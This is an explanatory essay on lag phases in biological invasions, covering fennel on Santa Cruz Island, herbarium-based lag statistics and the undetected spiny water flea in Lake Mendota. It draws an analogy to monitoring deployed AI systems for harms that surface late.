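# Lag phases in biological invasions and the monitoring of deployed AI for delayed harm

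## What is a lag phase, and what has it to do with AI?

A lag phase is a period after a species is introduced when there is little or no growth or spread, before either speeds up. The term comes from the study of biological invasions, in which plants, animals or microbes that people have carried beyond their natural range multiply and do damage. Some introduced species stay scarce for decades before this happens. Control works best during that time, while the species occupies little ground, but land managers have little reason to spend money on a species that is scarce and harmless.

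Fennel, a perennial herb from Europe, went through a lag phase on Santa Cruz Island, off southern California. Beatty and Licari, in *Invasion of Fennel (Foeniculum vulgare) into Shrub Communities on Santa Cruz Island*, write that it arrived in the 1850s, probably with the sheep and pigs brought there that decade. Brenton and Klinger (1994), in *Modeling the expansion and control of fennel*, put its arrival in the late 1800s. In either case, it remained at low abundance in the island's grasslands for about a century, dominating only a few local areas. The Nature Conservancy, the charity that manages the land, eliminated more than 36,000 feral sheep between 1981 and 1987 and removed the last 1,500 or so cattle in 1988. A drought of four to five years ended in 1991. About three years later, fennel dominated almost 10% of the island, and in the densest stands European annual grasses were usually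 the only other herbaceous plants left.

Brenton and Klinger proposed four causes that worked together. Fennel came from a climate like the island's, and it grows and sets seed in mid to late summer, when nearly all its herbaceous competitors have died or stopped growing. Brenton and Klinger thought the third cause, the departure of the grazing animals, was the most important. The fourth was the return of the rain. The livestock had probably both carried fennel around the island and eaten it, so when they left, the plant was already widely scattered and nothing large was feeding on it. This explanation is a hypothesis. The last cattle left only three years before the drought broke, so the timing alone cannot separate the effect of grazing from the effect of rain. Brenton and Klinger also predicted that fennel would probably expand in the same way on two nearby islands, Santa Rosa and Santa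 Catalina, once the grazers were gone. Twenty years later, the US Geological Survey's *Native plant recovery in study plots after fennel (Foeniculum vulgare) control* (2014) also traced the release of fennel on Santa Cruz to the removal of the animals.

Surveys that Beatty published in 1991 found fennel on about 6.4% of the island, so the later change was largely a thickening of stands that people could already see. A manager who looked at the record in 1980 would have found about a century of evidence that fennel did little harm there. That evidence would have been accurate, but the manager would have been wrong to assume that it also applied to the island without sheep.

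### The question for AI

Anyone who judges an AI system by its record can make the same mistake. Developers train and test a model, then deploy it, or put it to use, for example as a public chatbot or as a component of another company's product. Post-deployment monitoring is the measurement of the system and its effects from then on. Suppose a system runs for a year and nobody reports a serious harm. In the second year, the users, the connected tools and the tasks may all be different. A latent risk is a potential for harm that is present at release but appears only under later conditions. A year without reports of serious harm is weak evidence against such a risk if the conditions that would bring it out have not yet occurred.

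The question is more pressing for an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download. Its developer cannot observe or recall every copy, much as nobody can recall a plant that has spread its seeds across an island.

There is no settled official guidance on how to monitor for such risks. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, describes the difficulties. NIST (2026) lists among the open questions how often to monitor and whether the level of risk should determine the effort. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) has already used models of populations and ecosystems to derive three indicators of AI risk. The narrower comparison between lag phases and AI harms that surface late is an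 unsourced inference, and its strength depends on how closely the mechanisms match.

### The stages of an invasion

A species has to pass through several stages before it does damage, and a delay can occur at any of them. Lieurance, Kendig and Romagosa (2022), in *The Stages of Invasion*, list five, with examples from Florida:

- Transport: people carry the species out of its native range, as the pet trade carried Burmese pythons.
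- Introduction: it gets into habitat that might suit it, through deliberate release, escape, or a ride in cargo.
- Establishment: it survives and reproduces well enough to maintain a population in the wild. Cold winters stop Brazilian peppertree at this point in most of northern Florida, although it has established itself further south.
- Spread: the area it occupies grows. Rhesus macaques left the river island where people had put them by swimming to the forest.
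- Impact: it harms ecosystems, the economy or human health. Melaleuca trees contain oils that feed intense fires, which kill native plants and release millions of melaleuca seeds.

*Invasion stages*, a glossary entry from IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, defines the stages only as far as spread. The fifth stage, harm, is worth keeping here because AI monitoring is meant to detect harm.

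Ecologists use different words for different stages of an invasion. *The Invasion Ecology of Sleeper Populations* (Spear, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) calls a species "nonnative" based only on where it comes from, a population "established" if it sustains itself, and "invasive" once it has reached high abundance and impact. Fennel on Santa Cruz was nonnative and established for about a century before it became invasive.

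Most introduced species never become pests. Pearson (2024), in *Biological Invasions*, describes a rule of thumb that Williamson and Fitter tested on early databases in 1996: about 10% of arriving species survive in the new region, about 10% of those form self-sustaining populations, and about 10% of those become pests. By these figures, someone who called every established species harmless would be right nine times in ten. For vertebrates, later work found success rates of about 50% at each step, so the same person would be right only about half the time. Since most species that have caused no trouble never do, a clean record is some evidence that a species is harmless. But the exceptions can look just like the rest until they start to spread.

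### Three things called a lag

In a 1999 book chapter on population explosions of invasive species, the ecologists Jeffrey Crooks and Michael Soulé distinguished several delays that observers tend to treat as one. Hawks summarizes the chapter in detail in *Why do some invasive species start to succeed only after a delay?* In *Lag times and exotic species* (2005), Crooks extended the idea to the whole invasion process and found lags in species' arrival, establishment and impacts.

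An **inherent lag** is the slow-looking start of ordinary exponential growth. If a population of 10 plants grows by 20% a year, it has 10 × 1.2^*t* plants after *t* years. It reaches 10,000 when 1.2^*t* = 1,000, which takes ln 1,000 / ln 1.2 ≈ 38 years.

| Year | Plants | Added in the past year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 20% |
| 10 | 62 | 10 | 20% |
| 20 | 383 | 64 | 20% |
| 30 | 2,374 | 396 | 20% |
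| 38 | 10,207 | 1,701 | 20% |

A warden who walked past every few years would report two quiet decades and then a sudden increase. More than three quarters of the plants have appeared in the last eight years, even though nothing about the plant or the place has changed.

Spread across land also has an inherent lag. In the standard model, which Hawks traces to R. A. Fisher and J. G. Skellam, the edge of a population advances at a constant speed, so the occupied area grows with the square of time. Brenton and Klinger cite an estimate of 3 metres a year for the edge of the fennel on Santa Cruz. At that speed, a circular patch that starts from a point covers about 0.3 hectares after 10 years and 4.5 hectares after 40.

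Hyndman, Mesgaran and Cousens, in *Statistical issues with using herbarium data for the estimation of invasion lag-phases*, reject the idea that an exponential curve contains a lag. For them, a lag phase ends with a real change from a low rate of expansion to a much higher one, which must come from population growth, dispersal or both. They are right mathematically, because Pearson places the end of the slow start at an inflection point in the growth curve, and a purely exponential curve has no such point. Where the curve appears to bend depends on the scale of the graph. If the vertical axis runs to a million plants, the 10,000 of year 38 lie almost flat along the bottom. The term "inherent lag" is still useful for this misleading appearance, provided that nobody takes it for a cause.

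A **prolonged lag** is a quiet period that lasts longer than ordinary growth explains and ends when the species or its environment changes. *Population growth lags in introduced species* (Kelly, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2021) explains that to identify one, an ecologist must compare the observed growth rate with an expected one. Suppose a survey in year 38 finds 50 of the plants in the example instead of 10,000. The population has then grown by about 4% a year, far below the expected 20%, so something has been holding it back.

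Whether a population counts as lagging depends heavily on the benchmark. Kelly and colleagues compared the growth of introduced deer, sheep and other hoofed mammals with the fastest their life history would allow, but real populations can grow more slowly for many ordinary reasons. Slow growth can also be identified as a lag phase only after the population speeds up. *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase* (Robeck, Essl and colleagues, 2024) found lags in about a third of the plant invasions it analysed.

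**Detection lag** is the time between the start of a population or harm and its discovery. It depends on the observers as much as on the species. Crooks and Soulé cite the medfly, a fruit pest that may have lived in California for more than 50 years before its discovery in 1975. The evidence is firmer for plants. According to Hyndman and colleagues, the first South African herbarium specimen of the grass *Nassella trichotoma* dates from 1952, but farmers there knew the grass before 1930.

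The delay continues after discovery, because someone still has to report the find. Kelsey Brock, whose job was once to record new invasive species in Hawaii, describes in The Wildlife Society's *Are biological invasions slowing down?* how she built up a backlog of unreported species that were new to the record. Such a backlog can make invasions appear to be slowing down.

The three delays can overlap in a single case. If nobody notices the plants in the worked example until there are 1,000 of them, the detection lag is about 25 years. The population then takes only 13 more years to reach 10,000, so an observer who dates its arrival from the first sighting will miss the slow start and think the species spread quickly. Records can also suggest a slow start that never happened. Hyndman and colleagues point out that people often search harder once they know that a species is a problem, so the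 records climb faster than the population does. For this reason, Sun, Everts and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty in *Dark invasions as cryptic components of biological invasions*. They use "detection uncertainty" for established species that nobody has recorded, and place lag phases under "temporal uncertainty", which concerns how a risk changes over time.

A deployed AI system may have no reported harms because it is safe. Each kind of lag suggests another explanation, and each explanation calls for different work, though this is again an inference from ecology. If the harm is already growing at a steady rate from a small base, the count may be reassuring even though the growth rate is worrying, and two or three careful measurements would be enough for a forecast. In the plant example, counts of 25 in year 5 and 62 in year 10 are enough to calculate the 20% annual growth. If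 the harm has happened and nobody has found it, the remedy is to search more widely and clear the backlog of reports. A prolonged lag is harder to deal with, because there may be no growth to measure and nothing yet to find. Spear and colleagues similarly say that sleeper populations, which stay scarce until an environmental change lets them multiply, are less predictable than populations in an inherent lag. In such a case, an observer can study whatever is holding the population down, as the sheep held down the fennel.

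### What can end a prolonged lag

Larkin (2012) lists several possible causes of these quiet periods, and three of them have drawn most of the theory:

- Environmental change: the climate, the land use or the other species in a place change in the newcomer's favour, and the change acts as a trigger.
- The Allee effect: individuals do worse when their population is small or sparse, for instance because they cannot find mates, so growth stays slow until numbers or density pass some level.
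- Genetic adaptation: the species arrives poorly suited to the place, and its growth picks up once natural selection has favoured variants that do better there.

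## How common are lag phases, and how are they detected in records?

To study what ends a prolonged lag, ecologists first have to find populations that went through one. They rarely have direct counts from the early years, because hardly anyone surveys a plant while it is scarce and harmless. Most of the evidence about those years comes from herbaria, collections of dried, pressed plants. Each specimen normally has a label with the place and date of collection, and many herbaria have put this information in public databases. An ecologist can download the records of one species from one region and plot the number of specimens against time. If the species stayed scarce for decades and then spread, the plot should show few specimens at first and many later.

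How often such series show a lag depends heavily on the statistical method. Two teams analysed the same New Zealand specimens. One found a lag phase in at least 95% of the series, while the other found one in 28%, or in 12% when it ignored the years without specimens.

### What herbarium specimens leave out

Some herbarium specimens come from organised surveys, but botanists collected most of them at their own discretion as they travelled. Hyndman and colleagues add that some herbaria at times did not welcome weeds, while others at times sought out alien plants (those that people have brought from elsewhere). The number of collectors has also changed greatly. A rise in specimens can therefore mean that the plant became more common, that people collected more of it, or both.

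Statisticians call the amount of searching behind a count its exposure. If collectors took 10 specimens of a plant in one decade and 20 in the next, but made twice as many trips in the second, the counts are no evidence that the plant spread. The same reasoning should apply to reports of harm from a deployed AI system, though this is an inference from the statistics, not a finding from ecology. If reports and conversations both double, the increase in reports is no evidence that the risk per conversation has risen.

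Records are usually sparse in the early part of a series because very few collectors were working when many of today's major invaders were establishing themselves. A series may begin with one specimen, followed by none for decades and then a steep rise. A curve with a lag phase fits such a series extremely well, but only because the gap contains no data to test it against. A population that grew steadily but went unsampled could have left the same record.

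The first specimen of a plant shows only that the plant had arrived by the date of collection. According to the label on the first Australian specimen of *Cakile edentula*, a seaside plant, people had known it in the wild there for 20 years. Measuring the lag from that specimen would therefore underestimate it by at least 20 years. Larkin, in *Lengths and correlates of lag phases in upper-Midwest plant invasions*, calls this missing time the lag before the lag. In northern Wisconsin, the specimens imply a lag of only seven years for Siberian elm. Larkin thought it improbable that a long-lived tree had become invasive so quickly, so the elm had probably been growing there unrecorded for much longer.

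A specimen can also sit in a herbarium for years before anyone identifies it correctly. Faccenda and Daehler (2025), in *Long delays in identification and publication of naturalized species*, measured this delay for 269 introduced grasses that grow wild in Hawaii. On average, 27 years passed between the collection of the first wild specimen and the first published report that the species had established itself (median 17 years). Correct identification took 18 years on average but had a median of only 4, so botanists identified most of the grasses fairly quickly but took decades over some.

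Anyone who dates a plant's escape into the wild from the published report will therefore count the years it took to publish the report as part of the lag. Using the date on the specimen avoids this, but the newest specimens may not be in the databases yet, so Larkin left out specimens collected after 2008, and Robeck and colleagues used only those from before 2014.

### Looking for a bend in the running total

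Aikio, Duncan and Hulme (2010), in *Lag-phases in alien plant invasions*, tried to separate real lags from these artefacts. They reasoned that if a population is not changing and people search equally hard every year, specimens accumulate at a steady rate. A graph of the running total is then a straight line, which should bend upwards when the population starts to spread. Their method looks for the bend in four steps:

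1. For each year, divide the number of specimens of the species by the number of specimens of all alien species. This is the correction for exposure.
2. Add up the results year by year to get a running total.
3. Fit a straight line to the early part of the total and a second line or curve to the rest. Try each possible year as the join, and keep the one that leaves the smallest squared errors.
4. Compare this two-part model with a model that has no join, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. If the two-part model wins and specimens accumulate faster after the join, the join marks the end of the lag.

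Aikio and colleagues tried four shapes for the second part: a straight line, an exponential curve, an S-shaped logistic curve and a von Bertalanffy curve, which climbs fastest at the start and then levels off. They checked the method on simulated data, then applied it to 105 weed species in New Zealand. Nearly all the weeds had a lag phase, with an average length of 20 to 30 years, and 4% of the species had a lag of more than 40 years.

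Larkin used the same approach, with two of the curves, on plants that are invasive or potentially invasive in Wisconsin and around southern Lake Michigan. Of the 257 series with enough specimens, 197 (77%) showed a lag. The lags lasted 3 to 140 years, with a mean of 47. In another 46 series the two-part model fitted best, but specimens did not accumulate faster after the join, so Larkin did not count a lag. A single straight line fitted the remaining 14 best.

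*The impacts of biological invasions*, a 2025 review, cites the range of 3 to 140 years as a result for 197 plants, but 197 is the number of series. Larkin had specimens of only 127 species, so the total counts many plants two or three times.

Larkin also tested how much the length of the record matters by keeping only the first 50 years of each series for species first collected before 1958. In 43% of cases, a series that had shown a lag at full length no longer fitted a two-part model, so an analyst with only those 50 years of data would have seen no sign of a change. Many of those lags had presumably not ended by the fiftieth year, or had ended too recently to show.

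### Yearly counts instead of running totals

Hyndman and colleagues objected to the running totals because each total includes all the earlier ones, so an unusual year affects every later point. Suppose collectors find an average of one specimen a year from a population that never changes, but by chance they find only 12 in the first 20 years instead of 20. The running total will tend to stay about eight short in every later year, and the regression will count each of those years as new evidence of a slow start. The scatter also grows with the total, whereas the regression assumes it stays constant. As a result, the standard errors can be far too small, and the analysis finds lags with more confidence than the data justify. Econometricians call this problem spurious regression.

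The fitted curves were also implausible. All four models imply that the rate of collecting jumps as soon as the lag ends. But a population that has just begun to grow faster is still small, so that rate should barely change at first. A sudden jump more likely means that collectors had started to pay attention to the plant, or that a single event had scattered it across the region. The logistic and von Bertalanffy curves, which gave the best fits in both studies, are also implausible because they level off. A running total levels off only if people stop collecting the plant, but a plant that has filled its range should still turn up in surveys.

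Hyndman and colleagues therefore modelled the number of specimens in each year:

*nₜ* ~ Poisson(*Nₜ* × exp[*f*(*t*)])

- *nₜ* is the number of specimens of the species that people collected in year *t*.
- *Nₜ* is the number of specimens of all alien species that they collected in the same year. It stands in for exposure.
- *f*(*t*) describes how the species' share of those specimens changes over time. The share itself is exp[*f*(*t*)], which can never be negative, as a straight line through the counts could.
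- The Poisson distribution is the standard one for counts of independent events. Its variance equals its mean, so the model expects more scatter in years with more specimens.

Suppose a plant makes up 0.4% of alien specimens, so that *f*(*t*) = ln 0.004 ≈ −5.5. Under the model, the expected number of specimens of this plant is two in a year when collectors bring in 500 alien specimens, and four if they bring in 1,000 the next year, with *f* unchanged. When the expected number is two, the chance of finding none is e⁻² ≈ 14%, so an occasional year without the plant is weak evidence that *f* has changed.

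In this model, a lag phase is a flat stretch of *f* that ends at a breakpoint. After that, *f* consists of straight pieces that join at further breakpoints, so it can rise quickly, slow down or fall. Because *f* is a logarithm, a straight rising piece means that the share grows by a constant percentage each year. But the first piece is always flat, so no version of the model describes a plant whose share grows exponentially from the first year. The best fit for such a plant probably has a very early breakpoint, so ordinary exponential growth can still show up as a short lag.

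The computer fits versions with different numbers and positions of breakpoints, along with one in which *f* is flat throughout. It keeps the version with the lowest AIC, corrected for small samples:

AICc = 2*k* − 2 ln *L* + 2*k*(*k* + 1) / (*m* − *k* − 1)

Here *k* is the number of estimated parameters, *L* is the likelihood (how probable the model makes the observed counts) and *m* is the number of yearly counts. An extra breakpoint raises *k*, so it has to improve the fit enough to offset that increase. Hyndman and colleagues counted a lag if the selected model had at least one breakpoint and *f* rose after the first. They measured the lag from the first specimen to that breakpoint.

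They then reanalysed the series from both earlier studies, treating New Zealand's North and South Islands separately. They ran each analysis twice, first treating a year without specimens of the species as a true zero and then as missing data.

| | New Zealand | US Midwest |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 191 | 257 |
| Lags in the original study | at least 95% | 77% |
| Lags in the reanalysis, empty years as zeros | 53 (28%), mean 25 years | 102 (40%), mean 33 years |
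| Lags in the reanalysis, empty years as missing | 12%, mean 39 years | 63 (25%), mean 37 years |

An empty year may mean that botanists searched and found nothing, or that nobody interested in alien plants went to the right place. Counting every empty year as a zero can make decades of neglect look like evidence that the plant was scarce, but leaving them all out discards real evidence of scarcity. If collectors found a plant in only one year out of ten, an analysis that omits empty years includes only that year. The figures of 12% and 25% therefore probably miss some real lags. Nobody can reconstruct the habits of every past collector, so the correct treatment probably lies between counting all empty years and omitting them all.

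The longest lags in the New Zealand study were the least robust. Every very long lag that the reanalysis did not confirm came from a series with a single early specimen followed by several decades without any. The first plants in such a series may have died out, and a later introduction may have started the invasion.

Hyndman and colleagues concluded that these data give little support to the idea that lag phases are the norm. They also warned against reading the remaining 72% and 60% of series as proof of no lag. Many of the series are small and full of gaps, so the test has little power and would probably miss a short lag. The test can also detect a "phantom" lag in a population that expands very slowly, because its first decades look almost flat. Three of the Midwestern lags were statistically significant but lasted much less than a year, which makes them biologically meaningless.

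The correction for exposure is only approximate. It assumes that collectors' interest in a particular weed rises and falls with their interest in alien plants generally, so it cannot account for a special effort to find that weed. Larkin also found that alien plants made up a growing proportion of all specimens in the two Midwestern databases. If that growth reflects real spread, a plant that spreads as fast as the average alien will remain a constant share of alien specimens, and the model will show a flat *f* even though the plant is spreading.

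### Two plants that test the method

There are only 50 specimens of the pasture plant *Holcus lanatus* from New Zealand's South Island. Aikio and colleagues estimated that its lag lasted 91 years. Hyndman and colleagues estimated 92 years when they counted years without specimens as zeros, but found no significant lag when they treated those years as missing. More than six decades of the supposed lag have no specimens, so it is impossible to tell from the record whether the plant was scarce or simply uncollected.

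The Australian record of *Cakile maritima*, a coastal relative of the plant with the 20-year-old label, is much better, with 603 specimens. The method finds a lag that ended in 1949, 52 years after the first specimen, and leaving out the empty years changes this by only one year. But during those 52 years, collectors were already finding the plant in Western Australia, South Australia and Victoria. Its range seems to have been expanding rapidly along the south coast while the number of specimens stayed low. The better data made the estimate more stable, but counting specimens still missed the spread that mapping them would have shown.

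The size of the study area can also matter. In Larkin's analysis, the shrub *Frangula alnus* has a long lag around southern Lake Michigan, and Hyndman and colleagues cite Larkin's graph as an example of a good fit across a stretch with no data. Aiello-Lammens (2020), in *Observations of extended lag phase of nonnative invasive Frangula alnus*, looked at the shrub's whole invaded range in northeastern and central North America, using specimens from about 1880 onwards. To correct for exposure, he compared the number of these specimens with the number from ecologically similar native species, which does not grow merely because alien plants are spreading.

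On that larger map, *Frangula alnus* had an early lag, but the area it occupied had grown steadily since about 1920. Earlier reports had put the end of the lag at about 1970. The shrub probably arrived several times, in places as far apart as southern Ontario and the mid-Atlantic coast. One possible explanation is that a single district can stay nearly empty for decades while the species fills other parts of the continent, so the local record starts to climb only when the shrub arrives there in large numbers. Aiello-Lammens left open whether long lags appear only at particular scales.

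### A larger sample from nine regions

Robeck and colleagues applied the yearly-count method to far more plants. The team included Mohsen Mesgaran, who had helped develop the method with Hyndman. They assembled 12,538 series for alien plants with established populations in Australia, the two main islands of New Zealand, Madagascar, South Africa, Japan, Great Britain, Ireland and the United States. After they removed duplicates, specimens without a date or location, and series with fewer than 15 records, 5,711 series for 3,505 species remained.

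They found a lag in 1,998 of these series, or 35%. The proportion ranged from 24% on New Zealand's North Island to 40% in the United States. The New Zealand specimens come from the same herbarium as those in the earlier reanalysis, and the number of lags is again 53, so the New Zealand results are not an independent check on that reanalysis. The other seven regions add new evidence, and all except the United States have rates between about 30% and 37%.

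Of 1,292 species that had established themselves in more than one of the regions, 58% showed a lag in some regions but not others, 12% showed one everywhere and 30% showed none anywhere. Whether the records show a lag therefore depends as much on the place, or on the people collecting there, as on the plant.

The median lag was 34 years, and regional medians ranged from 15 years in Ireland to 37 in Britain and the United States. In Britain, 13% of the species had lags of more than 100 years, as did 9% in Australia and 5% in the United States. Robeck and colleagues point out that Britain and Australia also have long histories of collecting, so very long lags are more likely to appear in their records.

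The longest lag, 320 years, is for the sycamore, *Acer pseudoplatanus*, first recorded in Britain in 1613. Extremes like this depend on one very old date, and such dates can be doubtful. The longest Australian lag, 221 years, is for the South American grass *Nassella trichotoma* and starts from a record dated 1770. That is 18 years before the first British settlement in Australia, so the date seems more likely to be a database error than a true record. The median is much more reliable because a few wrong dates barely change it.

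These percentages cover only lags that had already ended. If a plant's share of specimens stayed flat until the data stopped, the method detects no lag, even though the plant may have been in the middle of one. Larkin treated such series as censored, meaning that the event had not happened by the end of the observations but still might. The minimum of 15 records can also leave out unfinished lags. It helped to remove more than half of the series that Robeck and colleagues had collected, and it excludes rarely collected plants, which are the most likely to be in an unfinished lag.

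A manager assessing a scarce plant also needs to know the probability that it will spread, which these studies do not provide. Aikio and colleagues studied weeds, and Larkin chose plants from lists of invasive and potentially invasive species, so their results describe how many troublesome plants had a lag phase. The proportion of scarce plants that will become troublesome could be far smaller. Robeck and colleagues included all kinds of established aliens, but their figure of 35% is still the share of well-recorded plants with a completed lag.

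### Lags dated from planting

For garden and forestry plants, planting lists and nursery catalogues can supply a starting date without relying on herbaria. *Species that invade natural areas have shorter lag times* (2025) used more than 130 years of nursery catalogues from New Zealand. Of 1,395 ornamental species on sale, 340 (24%) had established themselves in the wild by 2020, on average 60 years after their first catalogue entry. Those that went on to invade natural areas had taken less time to establish than the others.

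That interval ends when a plant establishes itself, whereas the herbarium lags end when it starts to spread faster, so the 60 years is not directly comparable with the median of 34. The average also leaves out the 1,055 species that had not escaped by 2020. Some of them may still escape, which would add more long delays. The study concludes that New Zealand has a substantial invasion debt, meaning that past introductions have already made future invasions likely, because the country began to restrict imports of ornamental plants only in the last 30 years.

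Studies with better starting dates sometimes find short lags. Daehler (2009), in *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants*, cites a European estimate that first spread came 170 years after introduction for trees and 131 years for shrubs. That estimate came from comparing planting lists with published floras, which can appear decades apart. Daehler instead used direct records of experimental plantings in Hawaii. For 23 species that later became invasive, the average lag was 14 years for woody plants and 5 years for herbaceous ones. The tropical climate and the choice of species may explain part of the difference, but closer observation also avoids the long gaps between floras, a known source of inflated lags.

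### Animals

Researchers can sometimes count animals directly, which avoids the bias caused by collectors' habits, but there may be very few counts. Kelly and colleagues compared 36 introduced populations of hoofed mammals with their benchmark of the fastest possible growth and found prolonged lags in 17 (47%). The reindeer of St Matthew Island in Alaska increased from 29 to 6,000 in 19 years, doubling every 2.5 years, almost exactly the maximum rate. Sika deer in Poland increased from 54 to only 121 in 29 years, doubling every 25 years when they could have doubled every 2.4.

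However, 28 of the 36 populations were counted only twice, once at the introduction and once later. Two counts can show that growth was slow on average, but not whether it was slow at first and fast afterwards. Hunting, a population crash between the counts or steady slow growth would all give the same result. The 47% is therefore the share of populations that grew significantly more slowly than the theoretical maximum. It is not comparable with the 35% for plants, which required evidence that the growth of the record had changed.

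There are longer records of spread for fish. *Mapping Gaps in Current Knowledge on the Biology and Ecology*, published in 2026, tracked five non-native species in the Mediterranean by counting the squares of a 10-kilometre grid in which people had reported them. The rate of spread changed abruptly at least once for each species. Two of them, *Fistularia commersonii* and *Lagocephalus sceleratus*, had an initial lag, then spread much faster, and levelled off after about 2020. The study plotted running totals of newly occupied squares. These totals should level off once a fish has filled its range, unlike totals of specimens, but an early gap in reporting still affects every later point.

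## How can an established population go unseen under regular monitoring?

Herbarium records have gaps because botanists collected plants when and where it suited them, but even a scientific programme that samples the same place on a fixed schedule can miss an established population. Researchers have run such a programme on Lake Mendota, beside Madison, Wisconsin, since 1976, and they missed an invasive animal there, probably for more than a decade.

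### The spiny water flea in Lake Mendota

The spiny water flea, *Bythotrephes longimanus*, is a crustacean about a centimetre long, with a long tail spine. It preys on smaller zooplankton, the tiny animals that drift in open water. Biologists first found it in the Great Lakes in the early 1980s. By then the Mendota programme was sampling zooplankton every two weeks whenever the lake was ice-free.

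In September 2009, students on a class trip pulled up a net full of spiny water fleas. Their density reached about 300 animals per cubic metre that autumn. The lake holds roughly 500 million cubic metres, so UW-Madison Center for Limnology's *What Lies Beneath* puts the population at 150 billion. The researchers first assumed that the species had arrived recently and multiplied immediately.

Walsh, Munoz and Vander Zanden (2016), in *Outbreak of an undetected invasive species triggered by a climate anomaly*, tested that assumption against two kinds of stored evidence. The programme stores half of its zooplankton samples uncounted. Walsh and colleagues counted every stored sample from 2003 to 2008, and the September to December samples from 1997 to 2002. They found two spiny water fleas, both in a sample from October 2008.

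They also searched the lake mud, where the tail spines last well. In March 2015 they took a 115-centimetre core through the ice at the deepest point of the lake, cut it into one-centimetre slices and sieved each one for spines. They dated the layers using the decay of lead-210, a natural radioactive isotope. The deepest spine was in a layer dated to 1994, plus or minus 5 years. Spine numbers stayed low in the layers above it, then rose sharply in the layer dated to 2009, plus or minus 4 years.

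The two animals from October 2008 are firm evidence that the species was present about nine months before the outbreak. The evidence that it arrived much earlier is a few spines in one core, and burrowing animals or the coring tube can drag fragments down into older mud. If the dating is right, even the latest plausible date puts the species in the lake about ten years before anyone noticed it. Spear and colleagues report that it went undetected on as many as 200 sampling trips in that time.

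The delay was harmful. Researchers told WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, that the lake's main native grazer of algae, *Daphnia pulicaria*, had declined by about 90% since 2009 and that the water had lost about 3 feet of clarity. They had no way to control the spiny water flea, but if they had known about it earlier, they could at least have tried to stop boats from carrying it to other lakes in the region, which it has since reached.

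### A cool summer and a bank of eggs

Walsh and colleagues built a population model to find out how the animal could stay scarce for so long and then multiply so quickly. For most of the season, females produce young without mating. At times they also produce males, and mating then yields resting eggs. These eggs sink into the mud at the bottom, where they form a store called an egg bank and can survive for up to three years.

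The model includes eggs in the mud and two immature stages and one adult stage in the water. Temperature near the surface determines how fast the animals develop, reproduce and die. The eggs start to hatch after the lake bottom warms to 4°C. Walsh and colleagues started the model with a small egg bank in 1999 and ran it to 2013 using the lake's measured temperatures.

Development slows rapidly above 25°C, and the surface of Lake Mendota gets warmer than that in most summers. In the model, the egg bank stops growing when the mean July air temperature reaches 22°C, and Madison's average is 21.9°C. The population would therefore barely grow or shrink in an ordinary year, which could explain how it survived for years at low numbers.

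July 2009 averaged 18.7°C, the coldest July since at least 1895. The lake's surface never passed 25°C, and the population escaped its usual midsummer crash. The surface had also stayed below 25°C in 1996, 1997, 1998 and 2004 without an outbreak. But in 2009 the bottom of the lake reached 4°C around 1 March, more than a month earlier than in those years, so the animals had both an early start and a mild summer. The modelled egg bank grew to over 14 times its earlier size that year and changed little in any other year.

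The spiny water flea remained abundant after the cool weather ended, even through the hottest July since at least 1895, in 2012, because the enlarged egg bank could restock the water after each summer crash. Walsh and colleagues found animals with straight tail spines at all times of the year, which supports this explanation because animals that hatch from resting eggs have straight spines, while those born without mating have a kink. In the model, it takes three to four consecutive years with July temperatures 3°C above average to push the population back to its old level. A single unusual year triggered this increase, whereas most known triggers are lasting changes, such as the removal of the sheep from Santa Cruz Island.

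The model is not an independent test of this account. Walsh and colleagues estimated reproduction and death rates from animals they caught in the lake between 2009 and 2013, so they partly fitted the model to the outbreak it explains. It also predicts large populations in early summer that never appeared. In 2012 there were almost no spiny water fleas in the water until October.

They also could not rule out that new animals kept arriving from Lake Michigan, more than 120 kilometres away, or from undiscovered populations nearby. If most of the early animals were newcomers, the lake may have had no self-sustaining population before 2009. The cool summer could still have set off the outbreak, but the case would no longer fit the definition of a sleeper population.

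### The chance of missing a rare animal

It may seem implausible that 200 sampling trips could all miss an animal that was there. A short calculation shows how likely this is. Suppose there are *D* animals per cubic metre, scattered at random, and each pull of the net, or tow, filters *V* cubic metres. A tow then catches *VD* animals on average. If the catches follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of catching none is e^(−*VD*). For *n* independent tows,

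P(every tow misses) = e^(−*nVD*)

After the outbreak, Walsh and colleagues used a net half a metre wide. Pulling a net of that size up through 20 metres of water filters π × 0.25² × 20 ≈ 3.9 cubic metres. Two hundred tows filter 785 cubic metres, less than two millionths of the lake. At a density of one animal per 1,000 cubic metres, 200 tows would catch 0.79 animals on average, and the chance of catching none would be e^(−0.79) ≈ 46%.

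The routine net may have been narrower. Standard nets are roughly a foot (0.3 metres) in diameter, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Forget “Needle in a Haystack.” Try Finding an Invasive Species* (2018). A net that wide filters only 1.4 cubic metres in a 20-metre tow.

| Animals per 1,000 m³ | Animals in the lake | Chance that 200 tows all miss, 0.5 m net | Chance that 200 tows all miss, 0.3 m net |
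|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50,000 | 92% | 97% |
| 1 | 500,000 | 46% | 75% |
| 10 | 5 million | 0.04% | 6% |
| 700 | 350 million | practically zero | practically zero |

The chance of missing a population falls exponentially with its density, so multiplying the density by ten raises that chance to the tenth power. With the wider net, it drops from 46% to 0.04%. A population can therefore go from nearly invisible to almost certain to be found while it is still very sparse.

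By the same formula, when the expected catch is three animals, the chance of catching none is e^(−3), or about 5%. For 200 tows of the wider net, that expected catch corresponds to a density of about 3.8 animals per 1,000 cubic metres, or 1.9 million in the lake. If all 200 tows are empty, that is good evidence against a population that large or larger, but a smaller one remains possible.

Walsh and colleagues give the detection limit as 0.7 animals per cubic metre (last row of the table). That is one animal in a 20-metre tow of the narrower net, so it is probably the lowest density that a single tow can detect. At that density, a single tow would still catch none 37% of the time, but two hundred tows would have caught about 200 animals. If the animals were scattered at random, a population that escaped all those tows was probably at least 60 times sparser than the stated limit.

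Spiny water fleas travel in swarms that drift with the wind and currents, so they are easier to miss than animals scattered at random. If the 5 million animals in the third row lived in tight swarms of 100, there would be only one swarm per 10,000 cubic metres, and the chance that 200 tows of the wider net all miss would rise from 0.04% to 92%. Real swarms are probably looser, so the true chance would lie between those two figures.

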